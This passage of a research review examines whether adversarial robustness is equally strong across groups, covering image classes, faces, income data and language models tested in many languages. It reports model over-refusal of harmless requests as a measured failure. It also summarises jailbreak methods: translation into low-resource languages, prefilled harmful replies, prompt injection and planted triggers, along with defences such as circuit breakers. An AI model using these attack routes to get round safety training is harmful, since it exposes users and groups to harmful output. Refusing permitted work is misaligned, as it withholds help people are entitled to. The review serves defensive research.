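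The imbalance analysis is more general in that it allows any class centres, any shared covariance and several kinds of attack, but it covers only clean error. Hu, Wu and colleagues also report a flaw in the proof of one of Ma and colleagues' theorems about robustness and fairness. The flaw weakens Ma and colleagues' theory but does not affect their measurements on CIFAR-10.

The result for imbalance also depends on how common extreme values are. They are very rare in a Gaussian class, so a point far enough out on the rare class's side is overwhelming evidence for that class. Hu, Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are much heavier, so a point far from both centres is only weak evidence for either class. In that case, the best classifier assigns everything to the common class, with or without an attacker, if the ratio $R$ of common to rare examples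 is at least $2 + 4D^2$, where $D$ is the largest distance between the class centres along any one coordinate. When $D = 1$, a ratio of six to one is enough. The accuracy gap is then already 100 points, so adversarial training cannot widen it.

When the Cauchy centres are far apart relative to $R$, adversarial training narrows the gap. In one dimension, the distance from the midpoint to the Gaussian threshold is $\log R$ divided by the distance between the centres, so the threshold moves outwards when an attack brings the centres together. For distant Cauchy classes, the threshold instead lies a roughly fixed fraction of the way from the midpoint to the rare centre (a third when $R = 4$), so the same attack moves it back towards the midpoint, which helps the rare class.

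Hu, Wu and colleagues tested the theory on simulated Gaussian data, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, with ratios of common to rare class size of 1, 2, 5 and 10. In all three datasets, adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy between the classes at every ratio above 1. This widening grew with the ratio on the simulated data and MNIST, as the Gaussian theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, it shrank to almost nothing at ratios of 5 and 10, where the ordinary classifier already misclassified nearly every image of the rare class.

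They suggest that CIFAR-10 behaves more like heavy-tailed data, and they found its images more scattered than MNIST's. Poor separation between the classes is a plausible explanation that doesn't require heavy tails, since cats and dogs are hard to tell apart and the classifier was a small network with two linear layers. If two Gaussian classes were only one standard deviation apart and one was ten times as common as the other, an ordinary classifier would have 96% error on the rare class, which would also leave little room for the gap to grow.

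This result does not carry over directly to demographic groups, because in the theory the rare group is also the class being predicted. Black faces may be scarce in a data set used to predict age, for example, but the label is age, not race, and no threshold separates Black faces from the rest.

### Why equal accuracy can weaken robustness

A developer might respond to these gaps by training a network to be equally accurate on every group. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that this can make the network easier to attack. Their theory uses Xu and colleagues' two-class Gaussian model and treats each class as a group.

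The worked example from that model shows the conflict. Its best thresholds were $-0.56$ for ordinary training and $-0.35$ for adversarial training. Tran and colleagues' rule for equal errors puts the threshold at $-0.69$, further towards the easy class. Both classes then have a clean error of 0.96%, but average robust error rises to 4.2%, from 4.0% with ordinary training and 3.9% with adversarial training. Robust error also stays unequal, at 3.3% for the hard class and 5.1% for the easy one.

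Tran and colleagues prove that, among all thresholds between the two centres, the one that equalises errors has the smallest average distance to the data. If the two classes are equally common and have equal errors, half of all points fall on each side of the threshold. The threshold is then the median of the data, which is the point with the smallest average distance to all the others.

They then tested deep networks on UTK-Face, the face dataset that Nanda and colleagues also used. The networks predicted either ethnicity or age bracket, and the same labels defined the groups. They added a penalty to the training loss that grew as each group's loss moved away from the overall loss. Strengthening the penalty made accuracy more equal across groups, but it raised overall clean error and sharply reduced the average gap between the network's two highest class probabilities. They used this gap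 as a proxy for distance to the decision boundary, although it measures confidence rather than distance. Attacks gave more direct evidence in the ethnicity task, where boundary error, the part of robust error that the attack adds, was up to 9% larger in the networks trained for equal accuracy.

The conflict remained when the penalty was combined with adversarial training. Larger training perturbations increased the average distance at every level of the penalty but considerably reduced clean accuracy. A stronger penalty reduced the distance again.

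Their proposed repair changes the loss. The usual loss keeps growing as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so a few badly misclassified images can dominate a group's total. Equalising these totals can pull the boundary into a dense region of another group for the sake of a few outliers. The ramp loss,

$$\ell = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ 1 - y f(x))\bigr), \qquad y = \pm 1,$$

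stops growing at 1, so a hopeless case counts no more than an ordinary mistake. On UTK-Face it reduced the extra vulnerability. Tran and colleagues still regard the conflict as unavoidable, but their proof covers only linear classifiers, which cannot bend their boundary as a deep network can.

### Tests on faces, medical images and income records

Chai and Wang (2023), in *To be Robust and to be Fair*, are more optimistic because they study a different question, whether a small gap between groups stays small under attack. They trained networks to predict gender on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs, and compared younger and older people. Their attack raises the network's score for one age group and lowers it for the other. A small alteration to the photographs widened the difference in true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the network correctly identifies) from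 0.03 to 0.86. Training for fairness alone did not prevent this, but ordinary adversarial training slowed the change, and adding a fairness constraint to it helped further. In a later version, *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, Chai, Jang and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy and robust fairness reinforce each other. This is compatible with the UTK-Face result, because training against attacks can keep an existing gap from growing even though forcing accuracy to be equal can bring the boundary closer to the data.

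The clearest recent comparison of ordinary and adversarial training across groups of people uses income records instead of images. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to predict who earns more than $50,000. Without an attack, the ordinarily trained neural network predicted a high income for men 18.6 percentage points more often than for women. An attack on numerical fields such as age and working hours raised this difference to 24.2 points. Adversarial training prevented most of that increase but barely changed the original gap, with a difference of 18.3 points without an attack and 18.9 under attack.

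Adversarial training looks less favourable when measured by the gap between how often a model correctly identifies men and women who earned over $50,000. On unaltered data, the gap favoured men by 12.2 points for the ordinary logistic regression and 17.3 points for the adversarially trained version. This is only suggestive, because there were three runs, with standard deviations of four to five points, and the neural network's gap hardly changed. But Rivas and Frank also cite earlier work by Sooksatra and colleagues, in which adversarial training made a related measure of unfairness worse on the same data.

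Adding a limit on the difference in predicted high incomes roughly halved that difference under attack, but lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points compared with adversarial training alone. With the limit, both models recognised high-earning women more often than high-earning men on average.

Recent studies find that face models are more vulnerable for some demographic groups than for others, but they do not test whether adversarial training reduces the gap. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) measured how often changes such as added stubble or makeup flipped a model's decision. Lipstick flipped it for 10.2% of women and 7.8% of men. Stubble flipped it for 24% of Indian faces, the highest rate of any racial group. *FIDA* (2026) planted a hidden trigger during training, and this attack also worked unevenly across five racial groups.

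Group size does not always explain such differences. *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) attacked networks that compress and reconstruct faces, and found that a subgroup's vulnerability did not consistently follow its number of photographs. Older women were especially vulnerable because the alterations pushed their images towards those of other groups.

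In medical imaging, most of the evidence is about accuracy without an attack. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* cites a study in which detection of fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% worse for Black patients than the average across groups. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compared six models across patient groups, but its robustness test measured whether they relied on chest drains as a clue to a collapsed lung. *Hidden in Plain Sight* studied an attack that corrupted training labels for chosen groups of patients, so that the model missed disease in those groups while its overall performance hardly changed. Adversarial training defends against altered inputs, and none of these three works tests whether it protects some patients better than others.

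## How to measure protection group by group

A test of 60 languages or 16 target groups produces a long list of rates, which researchers have to condense to compare models. The usual summary figures measure different things, so the same model can look fair on one and very unfair on another. Some apparent gaps come from chance or the way the test works.

### Five summaries of the same results

Suppose there are $G$ groups, and let $p_g$ be the share of attacks that fail in group $g$. For an image class, $p_g$ is 100% minus the robust error, and for a language it is 100% minus the attack success rate. The last column of the table gives the value of each formula for the adversarially trained PreAct-ResNet18 that Xu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

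| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | CIFAR-10 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $\bar p = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g p_g$ | How often do attacks fail overall? | 44.7% |
| Worst-group result | $\min_g p_g$ | How well protected is the least protected group? | 17.3% (cat) |
| Best-to-worst gap | $\max_g p_g - \min_g p_g$ | How far apart are the extremes? | 48.4 points |
| Standard deviation | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_g (p_g-\bar p)^2}$ | How far from the average do groups typically lie? | 16.4 points |
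| Success in at least one language | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_g s_{ig}$ | How many requests can an attacker get answered by switching language? | Does not apply |

In the last row, $s_{ig}$ is 1 if request $i$ gets a harmful answer in language $g$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of requests. The measure does not apply to CIFAR-10 because an attacker cannot change an image's true class, such as from cat to car, to get an easier target.

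The average in the table counts every group equally. To measure what a typical user experiences, a developer would weight each language by its number of users, and a small language would then hardly affect the result. The gap and the standard deviation both shrink, and so appear to improve, if the best-protected groups get worse. The worst-group result cannot improve that way, but it reflects only one group.

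Gaps in percentage points can also look small when protection is high. If a model resists 99% of attacks in one language and 97% in another, the gap is only two points, but attacks in the second language produce harmful answers three times as often.

The share of requests that succeed in at least one language depends heavily on whether the same requests succeed in every language. Suppose 2% of requests succeed in each of 60 languages. If the same requests succeed each time, the share that succeed in at least one language is also 2%, but if successes are independent across languages, it is $1 - 0.98^{60}$, or 70%. Part of such a rise comes from having 60 attempts. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that trying several jailbreaks on the same request uncovers more failures, even when no single attempt is more effective. They also found that a model could be vulnerable to a request with one set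 of details filled in and safe with another, so testing one version missed about half of the vulnerable request templates. To isolate the effect of language, a researcher would have to compare 60 translations with 60 rewordings in English.

### Scoring image classes without an attack

Measuring a classifier's robust error normally means running a costly attack on every test image. *GF-Score* instead uses the classifier's confidence in each class. It builds on an earlier method, the GREAT Score, which gives an image $x$ with true label $y$ the score

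$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Bigl(c_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} c_j(x),\ 0\Bigr),$$

where $c_j(x)$ is the confidence in class $j$, between 0 and 1. A misclassified image scores 0, and one that the classifier recognises with complete confidence scores about 1.25. The method treats $g(x)$ as a certified lower bound on the overall size ($\ell_2$ norm) of any alteration that could change the label. The idea is that confidence can change only so fast as the image changes, so a larger lead takes a larger alteration to overturn. Like the robustness bias that Nanda and colleagues measured, the score therefore concerns distance to the decision boundary.

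A class's score, $\Omega_k$, is the average of $g(x)$ over its images. Each image needs only one pass through the network. The images come from a generative model, so the accuracy of the scores depends on how closely that model matches the real data.

*GF-Score* summarises the $K$ class scores in four ways: the lowest score, the range from lowest to highest, the average minus a penalty proportional to the range, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

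$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |\Omega_i-\Omega_j|}{2K^2\,\bar\Omega}$$

It is 0 when all classes score the same. If every score doubles, the range doubles but the Gini coefficient stays the same.

The study applied these measures to 22 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of models trained to resist attack. Cat had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dog in the other four. Car had the highest score in ten. Two of the five ImageNet models had a class that scored 0.000.

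*GF-Score* also concludes that more robust models treat classes less equally, but this depends on the measure. In the published figures for the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the average score has a correlation of about 0.87 with the range but about −0.80 with the Gini coefficient, so more robust models tend to be more equal by the Gini measure. Augustin2020, which has the widest range, protects its weakest class better (a score of 0.218) than Wu2020, which has the narrowest range (0.047).

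The narrowest ranges could also be partly noise. With 1,000 images in each of ten classes, the study's error bound is 0.069 for each class score, and it holds for all ten at once with 95% probability. The bound for the range is twice that, about 0.14, which is more than the ranges of 0.11 to 0.13 in the three most even models. The classes in those models could therefore be equal, but the bound is cautious, so the differences could also be real.

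Confidence values also depend on the temperature, which sharpens or flattens them. The original GREAT Score used attacks to choose it. *GF-Score* picks the temperature at which the models' ranking by score best matches their ranking by clean accuracy, which RobustBench already publishes. On CIFAR-10, this raised the rank correlation with RobustBench's ranking from 0.66 to 0.87, close to the 0.90 from tuning with attacks. On ImageNet, the correlation reached 1.00, though with only five models.

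The effect of temperature also gives reason to doubt that the scores are "certified". Changing the temperature raised one ImageNet model's average score from 0.28 to 0.58 without changing any labels, so every image stayed the same distance from the decision boundary. With the kind of confidence values used for ImageNet, a low enough temperature would give nearly the maximum score to every correctly classified image, even in a fragile network. The scores are therefore better for ranking classes and models than for guaranteeing a distance from the boundary.

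### Why harmful refusals need a harmless control

A language model can refuse a harmful request because it recognises the harm, or because it refuses many requests of any kind in that language. The harmful refusal rate alone cannot separate the two. Suppose a model behaves as follows in two languages:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusal selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
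| Language X | 90% | 5% | 85 points |
| Language Y | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Difference | 10 points | −45 points | 55 points |

Refusal selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. On harmful requests alone, language Y appears slightly less protected than language X. Including harmless requests as a control shows that the model is much worse at telling the two kinds apart in Y. If the test used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each language, the gap between X and Y, with 95% confidence intervals, would be about 10 ± 7 points in harmful refusal rate and 55 ± 10 points in selectivity.

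*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extends PolyRefuse, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, to 23 languages. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 41.4% in Sinhala, but it also refused 39.8% of the harmless requests in Yoruba, against 11.6% in Sinhala. Yoruba looks slightly safer on harmful requests alone, yet selectivity, the difference between the two refusal rates, was 3.7 points in Yoruba and 29.8 in Sinhala.

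Selectivity should appear beside the two refusal rates it comes from, because very different models can have the same value. A model that refuses 40% of harmful requests and no harmless ones has a selectivity of 40 points, and so does a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones.

The choice of harmless prompts also affects what a test can detect. PolyRefuse uses ordinary instructions, which can reveal that a model refuses harmless requests in Yoruba nearly as often as harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the dangerous words in each harmful request with safe ones and kept the rest of the sentence. This harder test shows whether the model responds to the harm itself or to wording that often goes with it.

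Brito and colleagues acknowledge that MiJaBench, their set of jailbreaks against 16 minority groups, has no harmless prompts. A model that resists most attacks on one group may therefore be protecting that group or refusing every prompt that mentions it.

### How much difference chance can make

Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 90% in all 60 languages, and a researcher tests each with 200 separate prompts. The measured rate in any one language will typically miss 90% by about one standard error:

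$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{200}} = 0.021,\ \text{or 2.1 percentage points}$$

The highest and lowest of 60 such measurements will be about 4.6 standard errors apart on average, or 9.8 points. The researcher would probably report a best language near 95% and a worst near 85%, even though all 60 are equally protected. Translating the same 200 prompts into every language usually shrinks this false gap, because an unusually easy or hard prompt tends to affect all the languages together.

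A 95% confidence interval for a language chosen in advance is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about 86% to 94%. This interval is not valid for a language chosen because it came last. Among 60 such intervals, about three will miss the true rate by chance, and the last-placed language's interval is especially likely to be one of them. The researcher can replace 1.96 with 3.34, known as the Bonferroni correction, so that there is at least a 95% chance that all 60 intervals contain their true rates. A last-placed language with a measured rate of 85% then has an interval of roughly 77% to 93%, which includes the true 90%.

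Another remedy is to find the worst language with one set of prompts and measure it again with a fresh set. In this example, the 85% would return to 90% on average. The new figure is a fair estimate for the chosen language, but another language may be the worst, so the true worst rate may be lower.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that chance inflates the common measures of disparity. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups. The best-to-worst gap, the variance and four other measures were all too large on average, and the error grew as the groups became more numerous and smaller. A model could therefore seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups only because there are more languages.

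For the variance, the square of the standard deviation, they give a simple correction. If $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of group $g$'s rate, then

$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{measured variance} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \sigma_g^2$$

In the 60-language example, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the correction reduces the variance to zero on average.

The correction matters little for some published results and a lot for others. Brito and colleagues used about 2,000 prompts for each target group in each language. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, which repelled 16% of the English attacks, the standard deviation across groups was 6.2 points, while chance alone would produce about 0.8. For the smallest Qwen-3 model, the standard deviation was 0.4 points, and chance alone would produce about 0.3.

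Researchers often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from their data and recalculating the result. Lum and colleagues found that this gives badly wrong uncertainty estimates for differences between groups, because the original data already contain one round of sampling noise and each new draw adds another. In simulations with 100 groups that did not truly differ, 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never included the true value of zero, even with the correction above. A second correction, which subtracts both rounds of noise, made the intervals include zero more than 99% of the time.

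They also tried this on the census income data that researchers often use to test fairness. Judging by the uncorrected intervals, a classifier was clearly better at identifying high earners in some racial and age groups than in others. After the double correction, the intervals included zero. Some of the groups were too small for the test to settle the question.

### Other sources of false gaps and false equality

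A small gap between groups is a good result only if protection is high. Brito and colleagues use the term "artificial parity" for cases like their smallest Qwen-3 model, which left every target group almost unprotected. In their tests, disparity tended to grow with model size, partly because a model that protects no group can't protect some groups more than others. This is a good reason to report the average or the worst-group result next to any measure of spread.

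Translation can create a gap between languages by changing the request. A bad translation may remove the harm, so that a helpful answer looks like a safety failure, or it may confuse a model that would have refused the original. Aziz and colleagues translated prompts with Google Translate, then translated them back into English and measured how similar they were to the originals. Similarity for harmful prompts ranged from 88 out of 100 for Khmer to 96 for several European languages. They note that this check does not show that a translation sounds natural or that the request is equally harmful in another culture.

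Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to check prompts in 11 of their 60 languages. The experts rated the prompts 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels. If the other 9% were harmless, a model with perfect judgement would refuse only 91% of the prompts labelled harmful. If the share of mislabelled prompts differed between languages, it would create a false gap in measured protection, but this is hard to check with only one or two experts per language.

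MiJaBench avoids translation by starting from separate collections of English and Portuguese hate speech. This keeps the prompts natural, but a measured difference in protection between the languages may partly reflect the different source material.

An incompetent answer can look safe or unsafe depending on the measure. Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests in one language and answers 30% harmfully. In another language, it refuses 40%, answers 30% harmfully and produces nonsense for the remaining 30%. The attack success rate is 30% in both, but the refusal rate is 30 points lower in the second. Aziz and colleagues count garbled or irrelevant answers as failures to refuse, while the scoring instructions for MiJaBench count changing the subject as safe. Neither convention is wrong, but a study can avoid choosing between them by reporting refusals, harmful answers and unusable answers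 separately. Separate reporting matters most in languages the model writes badly, because nonsense there may turn into competent harmful answers when the model improves.

Different mixes of prompts can also produce a gap. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the test prompts about group A are harmful, but only 20% of those about group B, its overall refusal rates will be 74% and 26%. Al Hasan and Biswas adjust for this by calculating what each group's rate would be with the same mix:

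$$\text{adjusted rate}_g = \sum_{t} P(\text{refusal}\mid g,t)\,P(t)$$

Here $t$ is either harmful or harmless, and $P(t)$ is the share of that type in the whole benchmark. In the example, both groups have the same adjusted rate. In the real data, the adjustment changed refusal rates by at most 1.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for Teuken. The adjustment cannot correct for differences within a type, such as one group's harmful prompts being more blatant. Brito and colleagues addressed this at the design stage by giving each group almost the same number of prompts and the same attack strategies.

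### When the judge is another language model

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers in dozens of languages, so most studies use a language model to label them. Researchers check this judge against human labels with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which judge and humans agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

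For MiJaBench, Brito and colleagues compared the majority vote of three models with human labels on 2,112 answers. Kappa was 0.81 in English and 0.73 in Portuguese. Accuracy was much closer, at 91.3% in English and 89.6% in Portuguese. Kappa differed mostly because the Portuguese labels were less evenly balanced, which made chance agreement more likely. The choice of judge mattered more. GPT-OSS-120B alone had a kappa of 0.78 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese.

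In the PolyRefuse study, Aziz and colleagues checked 600 answers labelled by GPT-4o mini, 100 in each of six low-resource languages. The human and GPT-4o mini labels agreed on 92.5% of answers, with a kappa of 0.787. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o mini labelled an answer a refusal and the human did not, which made the models look somewhat more cautious than they were. Kappa ranged from 0.630 in Burmese to 0.925 in Swahili, but with only 100 answers per language, some of that spread is chance. The check also did not include English, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o mini labels answers less accurately in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

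The measured gap between languages can depend heavily on which model judges the answers. With GPT-4o mini as judge, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on the harmful PolyRefuse requests was 92.7% in English and 50.5% in Korean. With PolyGuard, a model built for multilingual safety checks, the rates for the same answers were 97.2% and 95.6%, so the gap shrank from 42 points to less than 2. Switching to another judge, Qwen3Guard, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's selectivity in Burmese from 21 points to 5 but raised it in English from 89 to 93. Aziz and colleagues did not check the replacement judges against human labels, so it is unclear which figures are closest to the truth. Neuwinger and colleagues' results were less sensitive to the judge. When they had two other judges relabel 5,000 answers, their main findings still pointed in the same direction.

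Judges seem to agree more about over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) than about harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges on English prompts and found a kappa of 0.847 for over-refusal, but a correlation of 0.356 between the judges' rates of harmful answers. On a hate-speech benchmark, one judge labelled 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers harmful and the other labelled 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial help or came with a warning.

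Human labels can also help correct the rates. If the judge recognises a share $a$ of true refusals and mistakes a share $b$ of other answers for refusals, a measured rate $q$ corresponds to a true rate of $(q-b)/(a-b)$. Suppose the true rate is 90% in two languages and the judge never mistakes another answer for a refusal, but recognises 95% of refusals in one language and 80% in the other. The measured rates will be 86% and 72%. Correcting them requires separate estimates of $a$ and $b$ for each language, and so enough human-labelled answers in every language the study compares.

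## What adversarial training of language models leaves uncovered

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 protects the cat class poorly, even though the training set has as many cats as cars. For a language model, the training data may contain no examples from some groups, because it is often a short list of harmful requests paired with English refusals. Protection then depends on how well the training generalizes to wording, languages and kinds of harm missing from the list. Researchers have tested this fairly well for wording and a little for kinds of harm. For languages, almost the only direct evidence is one table in the appendix of a 2024 paper.

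### Shifting numbers instead of words

Searching for the most damaging text is slow because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) trained a model against strings of text that a search program had optimised to break it. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) moved the search to the prompt's embeddings, which can change by small amounts, so the attack can follow the gradient as it does with images. The whole training took about 1/300 of R2D2's computation.

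Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses an attack that shifts the model's input embeddings, and trains the model to refuse despite the shift, always with the same English sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack takes ten steps and can move each embedding by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations, because models trained only to refuse tend to refuse everything. In all five models tested, CAT also made attacks written in ordinary text less successful.

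Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, shifted the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt, during training. They expected activations to represent meaning more abstractly than embeddings do, so that training on them would affect more of the computation that produces harmful answers. In one test, they started the model's reply with the opening of a harmful answer. This attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B 48.8% of the time. Training the model to refuse, without any attack, cut the rate to 13.5%, and adding shifts to embeddings and activations cut it to 6.8%.

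Some theory explains why training on shifted embeddings should help against attacks in real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified linear model, an upper bound on the error under text attacks that falls as the permitted shift grows. But the benefit is not guaranteed in practice. *SecPO* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Training Llama-3.1-8B on a fixed set of text attacks left 1.8% of injections working, while six versions of training on shifted embeddings left between 2.2% and 7.0%.

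### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dispensed with the search for attacks. They wanted to disrupt the internal states that produce harmful text, whatever prompt had led to them. Their method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original and minimises

$$c_s\,\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(r_{\text{old}}(x_s),\, r_{\text{new}}(x_s))\bigr) \;+\; c_r\,\bigl\lVert r_{\text{old}}(x_r) - r_{\text{new}}(x_r)\bigr\rVert_2 .$$

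Here $r$ is the internal representation of a text, $x_s$ is a harmful text, and $x_r$ is a text on which the model should behave as before. The first term pushes the new representation of harmful text away from the old one until the two are at right angles. The second term keeps the representation of other text where it was. The weight $c_s$ falls during training while $c_r$ rises.

A model trained this way may begin a harmful answer under attack and then lapse into meaningless text. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Because the meaningless text makes the method awkward to score, *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) left its attack success rates out of a comparison. The effect on ordinary use is also less certain than it first appeared. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the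 published defended Llama-3 model scored 0.76 points higher than the undefended model on a test of chat quality, but a version retrained with the same recipe scored 0.18 points lower.

### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues, in their work on closing the distribution gap, explain why a model that resists elaborate attacks can still fail when someone puts a request into the past tense or another language. Developers want to minimise $R_{\text{pop}}$, which is Mądry and colleagues' worst-case loss averaged over $q$, the distribution of natural language. Training falls short of this in two ways. The attack used in training may miss the most damaging shift $\delta$, which Hu and colleagues call the adversarial optimisation error. Training also averages the loss over a fixed list of prompts instead of over $q$, which they call the data distribution approximation error.

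A stronger attack during training reduces only the optimisation error. Translating a request exposes the approximation error, because the translated request is ordinary language that the training list left out. Translation needs no search, and the same translation may work on many models.

Their remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates more of the missing language. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text and so can write a prompt to fit a given answer. For each harmful answer in the training set, they generated 1,000 such prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were defending, giving 1,600 in all. They then applied CAT to these prompts:

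$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\ x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta} L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\, y,\, y_{\text{refusal}};\, \theta)\Bigr] + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

The outer average now covers prompts from the diffusion model, $p_{\text{diff}}$. The loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ compares the harmful answer with a refusal, as in CAT. The last term penalises changes in the language model's responses to ordinary conversations.

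The results for Llama3-8B separate the two errors. The table gives attack success rates for two of the five attacks, then the share of requests on which at least one of the five succeeded. Helpfulness is the score on XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal.

| Training | Random scrambling (%) | Diffusion-written prompts (%) | Any attack (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99 | 98 | 100 | 0.660 |
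| CAT | 0 | 88 | 88 | 0.464 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0 | 94 | 94 | 0.444 |
| Circuit breakers | 56 | 92 | 94 | 0.672 |
| Diffusion-written prompts, no shifts | 88 | 23 | 88 | 0.536 |
| DAT | 0 | 32 | 36 | 0.464 |

CAT stopped the scrambled prompts but not those written by the diffusion model. Training on diffusion-written prompts without shifting their embeddings stopped the diffusion-written prompts but not the scrambled ones. DAT did well against both. The success rate of attacks with diffusion-written prompts fell from 54% to 22% when the training used 16 prompts for each harmful request instead of one.

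The fall in attack success from 88% to 36% overstates DAT's advantage over CAT against an arbitrary attacker. That attack uses prompts generated with the same technique as DAT's training data, although the requests came from a different benchmark. On the other four attacks, success ranged from 0% to 13% against CAT and from 0% to 8% against DAT. The experiment shows that training on a broader set of prompts protects against more prompts of that kind, but it can't show that the set covers most of natural language.

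Helpfulness fell from 0.660 to 0.464, the same as with CAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT cut the success of any attack to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT, but helpfulness fell from 0.748 to 0.464 with DAT and to 0.544 with CAT. The circuit-breaker score is not comparable because that method's training data included XSTest. Measured helpfulness also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, yet the latent-trained model in the table lost about a third of its XSTest score.

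Hu and colleagues give translation as a leading example of the failure they want to repair, but neither their main experiments nor their appendix tests languages separately. Their theorem offers little reassurance about small languages either. It states that

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the risk on diffusion-written prompts, $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the distributions of real and generated prompts. Suppose one real prompt in a thousand is in Albanian, and the diffusion model never writes Albanian but is otherwise perfect. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the two risks differ by at most $0.002M$, even if the trained model has no protection in Albanian. The bound concerns an average over all prompts, so it permits the same neglect of small groups as the original objective.

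Another way to change the average is to give more weight to examples on which the model does badly. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, weight each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is its loss under attack and a smaller $\tau$ favours the hardest examples more strongly. On Mistral-7B, the weighting cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% for a variant of CAT that uses no ordinary conversations. On Llama-3-8B, one version blocked every attack, but its score on a set of 40 harmless queries fell to 65%. They report results by type of attack, not by language. The weighting also can't help a language that has no examples in the training set.

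### One test in six languages

Zou and colleagues report a test of adversarial training by language in an appendix. They used Google Translate to put harmful requests into six languages and the answers back into English for judging. They compared Mistral-7B-Instruct with R2D2, the model trained against optimised text, and with a version of Mistral that had circuit breakers.

| Language | Resource level | Original (%) | Adversarially trained (%) | Reduction (%) | Circuit breakers (%) |
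|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | High | 50.7 | 5.8 | 89 | 7.4 |
| Italian | High | 50.7 | 9.1 | 82 | 6.6 |
| Ukrainian | Medium | 50.7 | 5.8 | 89 | 9.1 |
| Thai | Medium | 31.2 | 1.7 | 95 | 12.8 |
| Zulu | Low | 6.6 | 4.2 | 36 | 3.7 |
| Guarani | Low | 14.5 | 2.1 | 86 | 4.1 |

With adversarial training, average attack success fell from 50.7% to 7.4% in high-resource languages, from 40.9% to 3.7% in medium-resource languages and from 10.5% to 3.1% in low-resource languages. The low-resource languages had the lowest attack success in both models, but also the smallest relative reduction, about 70%, compared with 85% for high-resource and 91% for medium-resource languages.

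Adversarial training narrowed the gap between the model's best and worst languages from 44 points to 7, whereas on CIFAR-10 it opened up a gap between classes. But the languages started at such different rates that the gap is a poor measure of how well the training transferred to each one. The relative reduction in each language's rate is a better measure, and it suggests weaker transfer to low-resource languages.

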